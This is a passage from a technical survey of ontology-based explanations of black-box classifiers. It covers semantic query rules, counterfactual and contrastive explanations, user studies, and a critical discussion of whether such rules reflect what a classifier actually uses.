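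Similarly, p1 and p3 differ in their voices, their microphones and anything else the ABox leaves out, and any of these could account for the different outputs. The group suggests following up on a counterfactual, for instance by finding pictures of wild animals in bedrooms and running the classifier on them. It was also experimenting with generative models that could apply the edits to the data. OCCAM's interventions on images serve a similar purpose.

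To explain a class as a whole, the method adds up the edits from many counterfactuals. A concept's importance is the number of times the edits introduce it minus the number of times they remove it, divided by the number of exemplars or explanations. For p1 and p2 together, dyspnoea and sore throat each have an importance of 1/2.

These totals have exposed biases. In CLEVR-Hans3, the most important insertions for moving pictures from class 2 to class 1 were "grey", "grey large cube" and "grey large", which matches the bias the dataset's designers planted. Filandrianos and colleagues also ran a scene classifier on photographs from COCO, a collection with annotated objects. The edits that turned other scenes into a "computer room" often added people but never computers. They suspected a bug, then found that most of the pictures the classifier labelled "computer room" showed people working in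 rooms that looked like laboratories and had no computers.

Such a pattern could come from the explanation dataset instead of the classifier. To check this, *Choose your Data Wisely* repeated the comparison between bedrooms and veterinarians' offices on Visual Genome. It found similar edits and took them as evidence that the bias lay in the classifier. But Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO's larger collection, so the second test doesn't use an independent sample, although its annotations and selection of pictures differ.

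The evidence is better for a classifier that predicted COVID-19 from coughs. The explanation dataset described recordings by symptoms and sex, and changing the sex from male to female was among the most common edits for turning a negative result into a positive one. The researchers then found that 42% of the women in the classifier's training data had tested positive, compared with 27% of the men, which is a plausible source of the bias.

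The results for symptoms are harder to interpret. The text lists "symptom" and "respiratory" as the most frequent insertions, but the table beside it gives them importances of −1.298 and −1.278, which by the paper's definition would mean that the edits usually remove them.

### From sets to graphs

Each of the three versions keeps more of the ABox's structure than the last. The 2022 version describes an item by a set of concepts. The 2023 version gives each object its own set and adds the object's outgoing roles, so a cat that is eating a fish becomes {Cat, ∃eating.Fish}. *Structure Your Data* keeps the whole graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each relation, and measures how much editing it takes to turn one graph into another.

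Finding the edits with the lowest total weight that turn one graph into another is NP-hard, and a set of 500 photographs has about 125,000 pairs. The 2024 method therefore computes an approximate total weight for roughly half the pairs and uses the results to train a graph neural network, which turns each graph into a list of numbers so that similar graphs get similar lists. To explain a photograph, the method retrieves the most similar graph from another class and computes the edits only for that pair.

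This makes retrieval fast but no longer guarantees a minimal change. The retrieved graph was the closest one in 19.4% of cases for bird photographs, and in 24.8% and 21.4% for two selections from Visual Genome, though closeness was itself measured by the approximate cost. For birds, the explanations still required fewer edits on average than those of the earlier method (10.5 instead of 11.73). For the two selections from Visual Genome, the two methods chose the same counterfactual about three quarters of the time.

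### The user studies

The group tested its counterfactuals on people using CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. Participants saw a bird and two counterfactual images from different methods, then chose one or answered "can't tell". In the 2023 study, they chose the bird closer in meaning to the original, disregarding posture and background. One competing method, by Vandenhende and colleagues, uses the classifier's internals and exchanges regions of pixels. Both studies had 33 participants. Those in the 2024 study were student volunteers aged 19 to 25 who knew nothing about bird species.

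| Method tested | Rival method | Preferred the method tested | Preferred the rival | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first classifier | pixel regions | 34.93% | 14.65% | 50.42% |
| 2023, second classifier | pixel regions | 23.65% | 13.68% | 62.67% |
| 2024 | pixel regions | 48.42% | 26.27% | 25.31% |
| 2024 | 2023 method | 48.86% | 19.32% | 31.82% |

Participants were asked about resemblance between birds. Those who had a preference usually chose the semantic method, although in the 2023 study at least half the answers were "can't tell". These answers don't establish the 2023 paper's conclusion that the explanations are understandable and satisfactory to users, because an image can closely resemble the original without helping anyone understand the classifier.

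*Structure Your Data* reports a second experiment that comes closer to measuring understanding. Participants first saw unlabelled pictures from two species, "class A" and "class B". They then studied pairs of training examples with the edits that lead from A to B, and finally sorted test pictures without help. The 17 people who saw the training pictures along with their graphs sorted 93.88% of the test pictures correctly. The 16 who saw only the graphs and the edits sorted 89.28% correctly.

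The second group's result is impressive because its members learned to recognise birds from diagrams of the birds' parts. The comparison with the pixel method is weaker because that method's figure of 82.1% comes from the earlier paper by Vandenhende and colleagues, in which different people took the test.

The experiment also can't separate what participants learned about the classifier from what they learned from the human annotations in the graphs. Someone could learn from the annotations that the bird species have different bills even if the classifier never used the bill. A control group that studied annotated pairs chosen without the classifier would have shown how much of the learning came from the annotations alone. According to the appendix to *Structure Your Data*, the group did not repeat the test with everyday scenes because participants would sort the pictures by common sense.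 If a classifier relied on televisions to recognise bedrooms, participants would ignore the edits that revealed this. The test therefore can't measure how well explanations reveal a classifier's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

### When the classifier is itself a concept

A counterfactual is easier to verify if the classifier is a description-logic concept, such as one produced by DL-Learner. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sieger, Heindorf and colleagues, 2023) uses the concept Female ⊓ ∃hasChild.⊤, which classifies people as mothers. Removing either the fact that a person is female or the fact that she has a child changes the result. A reasoner can confirm this because the edited ABox is the classifier's actual input.

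Sieger and colleagues measure the size of a change by counting assertions, and they recommend materialising the ABox first. For example, stopping p4's finding s6 from being a cough requires removing both DryCough(s6) and Cough(s6), so the change has a size of 2. Adding an axiom that the TBox already implies doesn't affect this count, but it can change the path lengths in the Athens method.

They also asked 72 people to rate how helpful such explanations were, from 1 to 7. For family members, participants preferred explanations that mentioned relatives to ones about gender, even though both changes were equally small. The researchers suspect that people favour features that are rare and therefore characteristic. Their algorithm ranks equally small changes by how closely the edited individual resembles real ones. Its choices agreed fully with the ratings for families but poorly for animals,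 where two versions of the ranking had F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.33 and 0.37.

### Why one individual and not another

Researchers in logic have recently studied why a knowledge base implies that one individual belongs to a concept but not that another does. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two job applicants. According to the TBox, anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal gets an interview, and anyone who leads a group or has funding is qualified. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. Bob has published at AAAI, which the ABox does not list as a journal. The knowledge base implies that Alice gets an interview, but not that Bob does.

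Separate explanations for the two might not match. One could say that Alice leads a group, and the other that Bob lacks funding. A contrastive explanation uses one pattern for both:

- What they have in common: publishedAt(x, y)
- What only Alice has: Journal(y), hasFunding(x, z)

The variables stand for Alice, her journal and her funder in her case, and for Bob, AAAI and an invented funder in his. The whole pattern must hold for Alice and imply her interview, with no unnecessary conditions. Only the first line holds for Bob, but adding the second would imply his interview too. If an addition contradicts the knowledge base, the explanation also lists the facts it conflicts with. For example, the TBox states that postdocs can't lead groups, and Bob is a postdoc, so an explanation that has him lead a group must list this as a conflict.

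Koopmann and colleagues prove that a program with access to a reasoner can, in polynomial time, find an explanation whose difference has no unnecessary part. Avoiding conflicts is much harder and can require exponentially many invented individuals. Their prototype answered about 35 of the 50 questions generated for each knowledge base, taking at most ten minutes per question. The differences it found contained fewer than two assertions on average, partly because many of the ABoxes were simple. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

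Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, add a second type of question, in which the individual stays the same and the concept changes. Their example is why Bob counts as a theorist and not as an AI expert. People ask similar questions about classifiers with many classes, such as why one labelled a photograph "kitchen" and not "bedroom". Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues also include TBox axioms in the explanation, whereas Koopmann and colleagues compare only assertions.

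However, both methods explain what follows from a knowledge base, and a classifier's output does not follow from an explanation dataset. Adding the output as an assertion, such as MedicalAdvice(p3), doesn't help, because the methods could then explain p3's class only by citing that assertion.

The methods can be applied to the classifier only through a description of its behaviour, such as the conditions of an explanation rule. For the rule about a sore throat and a lung finding, a contrastive explanation of why p3 meets the conditions and p1 does not would be that both have a sore throat but only p3 has a recorded lung finding. Because the rule is exact, this contrast also distinguishes the classifier's outputs for p3 and p1.

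With a less complete rule, even that can fail. The rule for patients with a cough is correct, and p4 meets its condition while p3 does not. The classifier outputs MedicalAdvice for both, so there is no difference in output to explain, but a contrastive explanation would still cite p4's dry cough as the difference between them.

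## Fitting the vocabulary to the reader

An explanation that cites a dry cough is useful to a doctor, but an engineer who maintains the cough classifier may prefer one that cites microphones and background noise. An explanation dataset can serve both, because the rules use only the ontology's terms and anyone can replace the descriptions and axioms without changing the classifier.

### One classifier, two vocabularies

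Suppose an engineer describes the five cough recordings in her own terms and keeps the exemplars and the map M.

| Exemplar | Doctor's description | Engineer's description | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | sore throat | Android phone | NoMedicalAdvice |
| p2 | dyspnoea | laptop, hum | NoMedicalAdvice |
| p3 | sore throat, dyspnoea | Android phone, traffic noise | MedicalAdvice |
| p4 | sore throat, dry cough | iPhone, hum | MedicalAdvice |
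| p5 | sore throat, loose cough | Android phone, hiss | MedicalAdvice |

Her ABox links each exemplar to a device through the role recordedWith and to any noise through hasNoise. Her TBox places both kinds of phone under Phone, and hum, hiss and traffic noise under BackgroundNoise. The query

{Exemplar(x), recordedWith(x, y), Phone(y), hasNoise(x, z), BackgroundNoise(z)}

returns p3, p4 and p5, which is exactly the positive set for MedicalAdvice. The engineer's rule therefore cites a phone and background noise, while the doctor's cites a sore throat and a lung finding, and both have a precision and recall of 1.

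The two rules lead to different next steps. The doctor can consider whether a sore throat with a lung finding is a sensible reason for a consultation. The engineer can add noise to p1's recording and rerun the classifier to see whether the output changes.

Replacing the TBox only requires computing the certain answers again. Replacing the ABox also requires new annotations, which cost more.

*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* also notes that a developer and a medical professional, for example, need explanations at different levels of abstraction. It adds that a user could easily exchange WordNet for ConceptNet, another general-purpose source of knowledge, and that explanations would improve as such ontologies do. The exchange takes more work than this suggests, because the labels in Visual Genome are WordNet senses such as motorcycle.n.01,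 and a statement about ConceptNet's term for motorcycles doesn't affect the query answers until someone links the two terms.

### From giraffes and zebras to wild animals

Even a single reader may want more general terms than the annotators used. In the journal paper's example, a rule that sends pictures of "a giraffe or a zebra" to the class *zoo* becomes a rule about wild animals. The paper calls the shorter rule "semantically identical", but the two rules cover the same pictures only if all the wild animals in the dataset are giraffes and zebras. If someone added a picture of a lion and the classifier assigned it to another class, it would be an exception only to the rule about wild animals.

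If every A is a B, replacing A with B in a query keeps all the old answers and may add new ones, so recall can't fall but precision can move in either direction. For the five patients, the increasingly general terms "dry cough", "cough", "lung finding" and "finding" give recall of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1 for MedicalAdvice, and precision of 1, 1, 3/4 and 3/5. A reader learns nothing about the classifier from the last rule, because every patient has a finding and 3/5 is the share of patients in the positive set.

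### Physical entities and instrumentalities

This happened in the experiment with desert photographs. For the class "Desert Sand", the rule with the highest recall had only one condition on the content of the picture, that it shows a physical entity. Its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.49. The classifier had put 134 of the 273 photographs in this class, which is also 49%, so the condition excluded practically nothing. A recall of 1 means that every photograph in the class provably meets the rule's condition, which here is only that it shows something physical.

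"Organism", the corresponding condition for "Desert Road", is hardly better. Its precision was 0.54, while 51% of the photographs were in the class. WordNet counts plants and people as organisms, so the large majority of the photographs contain one.

"Instrumentality" is a harder case. It is WordNet's term for human-made things that serve a purpose, including vehicles, furniture and tools. A rule that required an instrumentality and a road had a precision of 0.92 for "Desert Sand", so it separates the two classes, but a reader can't tell from it whether the photographs show cars or chairs. A neighbouring rule that named a motor vehicle was easier to interpret. The term "communication" in another rule also needed explaining, and the authors suggested that it might refer to licence plates and traffic signs.

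Such terms arise because merging keeps only what two descriptions share. If one photograph shows a car and another shows a chair, the most specific WordNet term that covers both is "instrumentality". For a car and sand, it is "physical entity".

### Choosing a level

The simplest remedy is to delete any condition that every exemplar meets on its own. This removes "physical entity" without changing the answers, provided no other condition refers to the same variable. It doesn't help with "instrumentality", which excludes some photographs. In that case, a program could print the recorded labels beside the general term. For the rule about a lung finding, it could show the doctor dyspnoea for p3, a dry cough for p4 and a loose cough for p5.

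Liartis and colleagues propose two other options for future work. Experts could weight concepts and roles by how much they help a reader, or users could list the terms they want the rules to contain. *Concept Tree* (2019) applies a similar idea to decision trees that imitate a classifier. It groups a table's variables under concepts, which an expert defines or a program derives from correlations, and uses the groups to structure the tree. According to the paper, ordinary trees of this kind combine variables that a practitioner would consider unrelated.

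A program can also compute a preference for general terms from the ontology. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, do this by modifying Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Trepan labels examples with the network's outputs, including artificial examples that it generates itself. It then chooses the tests in the tree largely by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class:

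IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σⱼ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) · H(Sⱼ)

Here S is a set of examples, Sⱼ contains those with the j-th value of feature X, and H is the entropy, the sum of −p · log₂ p over the share p of each class. The modified algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies the gain by a weight for generality:

weight(X) = log n(X) / log N

N is the number of concepts in the ontology's axioms, including parts of complex concepts, ⊤ and ⊥, and n(X) is the number of these that fall under X, including X itself and ⊥. A feature missing from the ontology gets a score of 0.

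The same formula can score single conditions for the five patients, whose TBox gives N = 9:

| Condition | Patients who meet it | Information gain | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a finding | all five | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| a lung finding | p2, p3, p4, p5 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| a cough | p4, p5 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| a dry cough | p4 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| a sore throat | p1, p3, p4, p5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

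The weight raises "lung finding" to the level of "cough". The information gain eliminates "finding", which separates nobody, and would eliminate "physical entity" for the same reason. In the last row, "sore throat" is as informative as "lung finding" and more familiar to most people, but it scores much lower because this small TBox lists no kinds of sore throat. The weight depends on how finely the ontology divides a term, which need not match how well readers know it.

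### A test with 63 readers

Confalonieri and colleagues tested whether people understand the modified trees better. They trained one neural network on loan applications and another on heart disease records, and wrote an ontology of 28 or 29 classes for each. They extracted a small, a medium and a large tree from each network with each algorithm, making twelve trees. Using the ontology reduced average fidelity, the share of examples on which tree and network agree, only slightly, from 92.73% to 92.63% for loans and from 89.23% to 88.17% for heart disease.

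The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the authors. Of these, 34 saw the loan trees and 29 the heart-disease trees, without knowing which trees came from an ontology. They were unusually well educated, with 28 holding a doctorate, and 47 had some familiarity with decision trees. After a short video they did four tasks:

- Classification: use the tree to assign a described case to a class.
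- Inspection: decide whether a statement about the tree is true, such as that education can affect the decision for a woman.
- Comparison: rate which of two trees of the same size is easier to understand.
- Empowerment: say what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision.

In the classification and inspection tasks, participants answered correctly more often with the ontology trees and took less time on the answers they got right. They also felt more confident and rated these trees as easier to understand. All four differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0002). The analysis accounted for the complexity of the trees. Participants made more mistakes with more complex trees, but complexity did not significantly change the advantage of using an ontology.

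Participants again preferred the ontology trees when they compared trees side by side. The preference was clear for small and medium trees, but for large trees the evidence came only from the loan domain. For the empowerment task, the researchers measured how close in meaning each free-text answer was to the correct one, and they also report better understanding with the ontology trees.

The journal paper by Liartis and colleagues cites this study as a sign that ontologies make explanations easier to understand. That is fair, but the trees don't use an ontology the way Athens rules do. Trepan Reloaded only changes which of the network's own input features appear in the tree. It never replaces a feature with a more general term, such as "giraffe" with "wild animal", or describes an audio signal in clinical language. The study therefore can't establish whether readers understand a classifier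 better through an outside vocabulary than through its features. Liartis and colleagues suggest a user study to compare the two.

The result also has more than one possible cause. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the modified algorithm could not use them, and it put gender at the top of the small tree. Participants may have done better because the remaining features were more general or more familiar, or because some questions became easier. For instance, it is easy to see that education has no effect in a tree that doesn't mention it.

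Finally, all the questions were about the tree. Its predictions match the network's about nine times in ten, so someone who answered every question correctly might still be wrong about what information the network uses. A loan officer would probably want to know whether credit history affects the network's predictions, but can't find out from a tree that has no way to represent it.

### What "understandable" meant

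An anonymous reviewer of the journal paper asked for evidence of this kind in a review published by the Semantic Web Journal. The reviewer pointed out that other researchers had already studied how to find a query from its answers, so the paper's distinctive contribution seemed to be that its explanations were "intuitive" and "understandable". But the paper did not define these words, and its experiments were not designed to test whether the explanations had these qualities. The reviewer suggested defining properties that an understandable query must have, to judge the algorithms' output against.

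The group replied with a narrower claim, that "understandable" and "intuitive" refer to the terminology of the explanations, which may affect how understandable the explanations themselves are. The reply didn't supply the missing evidence and left systematic measurement to future work. In a later round, the reviewer wrote that the meaning of the two words was now clear and counted this concern as resolved. The group's later studies with bird photographs involved readers but tested counterfactuals instead of rules.

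The narrower claim is easier to defend because a doctor knows the term "dry cough" and can't read an audio signal. But it leaves out much of what makes a rule hard to read. In the mushroom experiment, KGrules-H and a rival method called RuleMatrix both agreed with the classifier on all the test items when given 4,000 rows. RuleMatrix used seven rules averaging 1.43 conditions, while KGrules-H used ten averaging 14.2. Terminology can't account for this difference in readability, because every method used the same columns and values. The journal paper describes the longer rules as more informative but says users may find them harder to understand.

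### Rules about pen strokes

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the vocabulary itself was the problem, even though each word in it is simple and a reader can easily picture one long vertical line in the middle of an image. Few people would recognise a zero from the best rule for the digit 0, which describes six lines using 22 conditions, not counting Exemplar(x). The conditions give the angle of every line, the position of most, and four places where lines cross.

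The group therefore drew the rules. The drawing for 0 is clear because the rule specifies enough positions and angles to place the lines. The rule with the highest degree for 5 also has six lines, but it gives positions for only three. Nobody can draw it reliably, and the journal paper concludes that it is not usable. Similarly, the best correct rule for 8 gives both a position and an angle for only four of its seven lines.

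The authors noticed that positions and angles helped them read a rule much more than lengths and crossings did, whatever the rule's scores. This could become the kind of criterion the reviewer asked for, such as requiring every line in a rule to have a position and an angle. Drawing rules has risks, however. Mann (2024) argues in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* that viewers easily misread visual explanations unless they are designed to highlight the relevant features, as a field guide to birds is. A drawing of a rule must give each line an exact length and place, even where the rule leaves them open.

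Axioms could make some of these rules easier to read without new annotations. The best correct rule for 7 includes a long horizontal line through all three cells at the top of the image. A definition could give this line a name:

TopBar ≡ Line0deg ⊓ Long ⊓ TopLeft ⊓ TopCenter ⊓ TopRight

The rule would then require a top bar that crosses a long diagonal, which sounds like a 7. The closed loop of a 0 or a 6 is harder to describe, because a concept built from conjunction and "has some" can require a chain of crossing lines but can't require the chain to return to its starting line. A program would have to detect the loops and assert them in the ABox. The group suggests having people curate the descriptions.

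### When a model writes its own axioms

Multimodal models can also try to explain their own classifications with description logic axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues compared these axioms with free text, lists of visible features, if-then rules and no explanation. The models saw one or five labelled pictures for each of two to four classes and then classified a new picture. The comparison covered 2,080 runs on photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects.

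Accuracy fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with axioms, but the loss varied widely among the four models. Qwen3 VL 8B fell from 95.1% to 83.0%, while Gemma 4 26B lost two points. Llama 4 Scout did about as well with axioms as with no explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 95% in every condition. The averages may therefore not hold for stronger models.

The language model that rated the explanations gave these average scores out of 5:

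| Scale | Axioms | Other three formats |
|---|---|---|
| easy for a non-expert to read | 3.97 | 4.92 to 4.99 |
| logically coherent | 2.97 | 4.72 to 4.89 |
| mentions the relevant things in the picture | 2.31 | 3.62 to 3.70 |
| points to what distinguishes the class | 3.10 | 3.62 to 3.91 |
| free of invented details | 4.40 | 4.46 to 4.81 |

The axioms were worse on all these scales, but they contained only a few more invented details than free text. Their main fault was omission. The researchers suspect that the models reproduce the form of description logic without including evidence that distinguishes the classes, because their training did not prepare them for the task.

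The instructions partly explain the low readability score. The prompt required the models to list only the axioms that applied, without natural language in that part of the answer. It also used irregular notation, such as hasVisualFeature(F1) where description logic needs a concept such as ∃hasVisualFeature.F1. It defined C ⊑ D as meaning that images of a class "tend to have" a feature, although the symbol allows no exceptions. Someone would have to rewrite axioms in this form before an OWL reasoner could use them.

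The test also did not measure what ordinary readers understood. Three researchers scored 192 of the explanations to check the automatic ratings, and their average scores correlated reasonably well with the ratings on six of nine scales. The results therefore reflect how a language model and specialists assess axioms. They provide little evidence about Athens rules, whose conditions can be stated without logical notation in a sentence such as "the patient has a sore throat and a lung finding".

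## What the rules found, and whether they describe the classifier

A readable rule can still mislead people about the classifier. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* reports the Athens group's 2023 experiments with KGrules-H on four neural networks. For the network trained on CLEVR-Hans3, the group knew what the rules should reveal, because the dataset's designers had planted a bias in the training pictures. The group had no known bias to check the rules against for the other three networks, so it is harder to tell whether those rules describe the network or only the data.

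### A network that made no mistakes

The mushroom network classified every training and test row correctly. The group extracted rules from random samples of rows and measured their fidelity to the network on held-out rows. It used only correct rules, repeatedly adding the one that covered the most new rows.

For comparison, it ran KGrules and two methods designed for tables, RuleMatrix and Skope-rules. According to *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RuleMatrix samples inputs together with the black box's labels, extracts a list of rules from them, and discards rules that are too often wrong or cover too few items.

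| Rows | KGrules-H | KGrules | RuleMatrix | Skope-rules | Conditions per rule, KGrules-H | Conditions per rule, RuleMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.70% | 97.56% | 94.53% | 97.01% | 14 | 2 |
| 200 | 93.40% | 98.37% | 97.78% | 98.49% | 14 | 2 |
| 600 | 99.60% | 99.41% | 99.43% | 98.52% | 13.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.58% | 99.90% | 98.50% | 14.2 | 1.33 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 99.72% | 100% | 96.85% | 14.2 | 1.43 |

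KGrules-H had the lowest fidelity with 100 and 200 rows, but the highest or joint highest with 600 or more. It took 1.67 seconds for 1,000 rows, while RuleMatrix took 11.1 seconds.

An anonymous reviewer for the Semantic Web Journal, who recommended rejecting the first version of the paper, thought 100% fidelity was unlikely unless the dataset was a poor benchmark. The reviewer pointed out that merging 123 suitably different rows would leave a query with no conditions. The group replied that such rows would be an adversarial example, and that the dataset's creators say logical rules can describe it exactly. The reviewer later wrote that most of the earlier criticism of the experiments came from a misunderstanding about whether the results were for single queries or sets of queries.

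The group's reply explains the perfect score. Because the network makes no mistakes, its outputs match the true labels, so any rules that sort the mushrooms correctly have perfect fidelity. Someone could extract the same rules from the labels without running the network. KGrules-H would also produce the same rules for two networks that were always right, even if one relied on odour and the other on spore colour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the algorithm can find accurate rules, but almost no evidence of how this network works.

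### The grey cube

The network trained on CLEVR-Hans3 classified 99.4% of the validation pictures correctly but only 71.2% of the test pictures. The difference comes almost entirely from class 1 (a large cube and a large cylinder), where the cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures. The network put 511 of the 750 class 1 test pictures in class 2 and 121 in class 3.

The best correct rule for class 1 requires a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. It covers 83 of the 125 pictures that the network put in the class, a recall of 0.66. To find out which conditions mattered, the group removed two of them in turn:

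| Query for pictures with | Network's output is class 1 | Network's output is another class |
|---|---|---|
| a large grey cube, a large cylinder, a large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| a large cube, a large cylinder, a large metal object | 108 | 547 |
| a large grey cube, a large cylinder | 93 | 0 |

The second row includes 547 pictures that meet the definition of class 1 but that the network put in other classes. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 572 pictures that have the three objects but no large grey cube, and the network put only 25 of them (4%) in class 1. It put all 83 pictures that had the three objects and a large grey cube in class 1.

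This is better evidence than a rule's scores usually provide. According to Dervakos and colleagues, the cubes in the test pictures have random colours, so apart from chance differences, the pictures with grey cubes should differ from the others only in colour. The comparison is therefore much like a randomised experiment, and it is reasonable to conclude that the colour changed the network's output.

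The third row is a better rule than the one KGrules-H found, because it is shorter and covers ten more pictures. Liartis and colleagues found it only by editing the algorithm's rule by hand. The algorithm probably kept the condition about a large metal object because the merged pictures all happened to contain one. They write that the shorter rule returns almost the entire class, but it returns 93 of the 125 pictures, or 74%.

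They also infer from the class 1 rule with a recall of 1 that the network learned to focus more on cubes than on cylinders. The rule requires only a large cube, with no cylinder condition, and has a precision of 0.09. The inference is weak because a rule that covers all 125 pictures in the positive set can contain only what they all share, so a single picture without a large cylinder is enough to remove that condition. Seven of the 125 pictures belong to other classes, and any of them could be the picture without one.

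The exceptions were more useful here. The rule that matches the definition of class 3 had two exceptions, both of them pictures that also contain a large grey cube, and the network put both in class 1. So a large grey cube seems to make the network put pictures from another class in class 1, as well as determine which pictures of class 1 it recognises.

The rules for class 2 are harder to interpret. The planted bias for this class is that the small sphere is always metal in the training pictures. The rule with the highest degree requires a metal cube and a small metal object, and has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.80. The group concluded that this bias had a much smaller effect. But 511 of the 1,247 pictures in the positive set are class 1 pictures that the network assigned to class 2 because it had to choose some class. The rules therefore describe a mixture of what the network recognises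 as class 2 and what it fails to recognise as class 1. The group suggests using pictures that the network classifies with high confidence in future work.

In 2022, Dervakos and colleagues compared KGrules with the table-based methods on this dataset, using 100 selected pictures. KGrules reached a fidelity of 85.07% with four rules, Skope-rules 77.18% with 20, and RuleMatrix 58.09% with 42. For the table-based methods, the group had to turn each picture into a row that lists the properties of one object after another. In that format, "contains a large cube" is no longer one condition, because the cube may be the first object in one row and the fourth in another. The group could restate its own rules for the table, but only as a large number of table rules.

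### Animals and roads in the desert

The third network was a ready-made one that sorts photographs into the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset. Its top prediction is wrong 44.82% of the time. The rules associated "Desert Road" with animals and "Desert Sand" with roads, roughly the reverse of what the names suggest.

| Class | Rule for photographs with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
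| Desert Road | an animal | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Desert Road | a giraffe, a field, a natural object, a body part and a woody plant | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Desert Sand | an instrumentality, such as a vehicle, and a road | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The network put 139 of the 273 photographs (51%) in "Desert Road". The precision and recall imply that about 164 photographs have a recorded animal, and 118 of these (72%) are in the class, compared with 21 of the roughly 109 without one (19%). That difference is large, as is the one for roads, where the precision is 0.92 and the base rate is 49%.

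However, every exemplar is in one of the two desert classes, so the rule about animals only separates these classes from each other. It doesn't mean that an animal leads the network to classify a photograph as a desert road. The network may well assign a picture of a dog in a kitchen to one of the other 363 classes.

To check the associations, the group used Score-CAM, a technique that masks parts of a picture, measures how much each part matters to the prediction, and draws the result as a heat map. In the three photographs the paper shows from each class, the animals mattered for "Desert Road" and the roads and vehicles mattered for "Desert Sand". In another photograph that the network labelled "Desert Road", the ground covered in dry grass mattered more than the giraffe.

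Liartis and colleagues suspect errors in the network's training data. If someone had labelled pictures of desert vegetation as "Desert Road" and pictures of desert roads as "Desert Sand", the network would have learned these associations. They point out that the network also often confuses "Desert Sand" with a third class, "Desert Vegetation". Mislabelling would explain the results, but they do not report checking the training pictures.

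An earlier experiment shows why such a check matters. Dervakos and colleagues explained three networks using 100 animal photographs whose annotations they had corrected by hand. For one network, they found a correct rule that it classifies pictures containing a surfboard as aquatic animals. They suspected that the network was responding to the sea around the surfers, and further investigation supported this. For another network, the best rule for wild animals required a nose, an ear and a plant. They traced this to the annotators, who had recorded noses and ears in some pictures but not in others. Both rules had a precision of 1, so their scores could not show that the first probably reflected the network and the second the annotations.

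### Digits

The MNIST experiment had no known bias to find, and its results are modest. KGrules-H produced correct rules for all ten digits, and together these rules covered every digit well except the digit 1. But individual rules covered little. The best correct rule for 7 returned 3 of the 24 images that the network classified as 7, and the best one for 2 returned 9 of 25.

The network had misclassified some of the images that the rules cover, and the group used the rules to suggest why. The network classified one 6 as a 0, and the image meets the conditions of the best rule for 0 because the loop of the 6 reaches the top of the picture. A 3 with a squashed upper half meets the conditions of the rule for 5, and the paper says that the network misclassified it for this reason. But meeting the conditions doesn't establish the cause, because KGrules-H builds a rule for 5 by merging descriptions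 of images that the network has already classified as 5. If the 3 was among the merged images, it had to meet the rule's conditions, whatever caused the mistake. The squashed shape is a sensible guess, and redrawing the digit could test it.

### Same outputs, same rules

Penaloza made this point more generally in his review for the Semantic Web Journal, noting that nothing guarantees that the classifier uses the properties in the annotations. The cough classifier might rely more on the length of the recording or the frequency or strength of the cough. The rules would then explain its outputs through irrelevant labels and mislead their users.

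KGrules-H receives the descriptions of the exemplars and the positive set, and nothing else about the classifier. Suppose one cough classifier responds to hoarseness and another to the length of the recording, but both produce the positive set {p3, p4, p5} for the five patients. KGrules-H then produces the same rule for both, about a sore throat and a lung finding.

The group conceded in its response that there is no guarantee, but argued that the rules are still useful indicators of the classifier's behaviour. It added that users can control what information an explanation considers by choosing the explanation dataset. That choice controls what the rules can mention but does not affect what the classifier responds to.

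The published paper takes the objection further than the response did. It accepts Rudin's term "summary of predictions" for its own method and keeps the word "explanation" only because the literature uses it. It then argues that it is reasonable to assume at least some correlation between the properties in the rules and those the classifier uses, if the rules are short and score well and the dataset's builder has considered possible biases.

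A rule that matches the positive set of exemplars correlates with the classifier's outputs on the exemplars by definition. But the classifier may not use the property in the rule. The match could be a coincidence, or the property could tend to occur together with the one the classifier does use, as sore throats might with short recordings. More exemplars of the same kind make a coincidence less likely but don't separate two properties that always occur together.

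The reviewers eventually accepted this uncertainty. One still thought that the annotations and the real basis of the decisions could be "completely unrelated", but considered the framework a useful tool and was inclined to accept the paper. Another, whose review accompanies *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, noted that it seems possible to define a rule for each prediction if there are enough concepts, and asked for a discussion of the trade-off between a rich vocabulary and meaningful rules.

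### How easily a rule can fit by chance

Liartis and colleagues give the same warning themselves. The richer the descriptions, the more likely some query is to separate the positive exemplars perfectly, and such a query may not hold for new examples. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data.

A short calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose someone invents 100 properties and tosses a coin to decide whether each of the five patients has each property. A conjunction of m of these properties returns a given patient with probability 2⁻ᵐ. It therefore returns exactly p3, p4 and p5 with probability

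(2⁻ᵐ)³ · (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)².

| Number of conditions, m | Possible conjunctions | Probability of an exact match | Expected exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.031 | 3 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.0088 | 44 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0015 | 242 |

On average, nearly 290 rules with at most three conditions would have a precision and recall of 1, even though none of the properties is related to the recordings. This happens because there are 166,750 such rules but only 32 groups of patients they could return.

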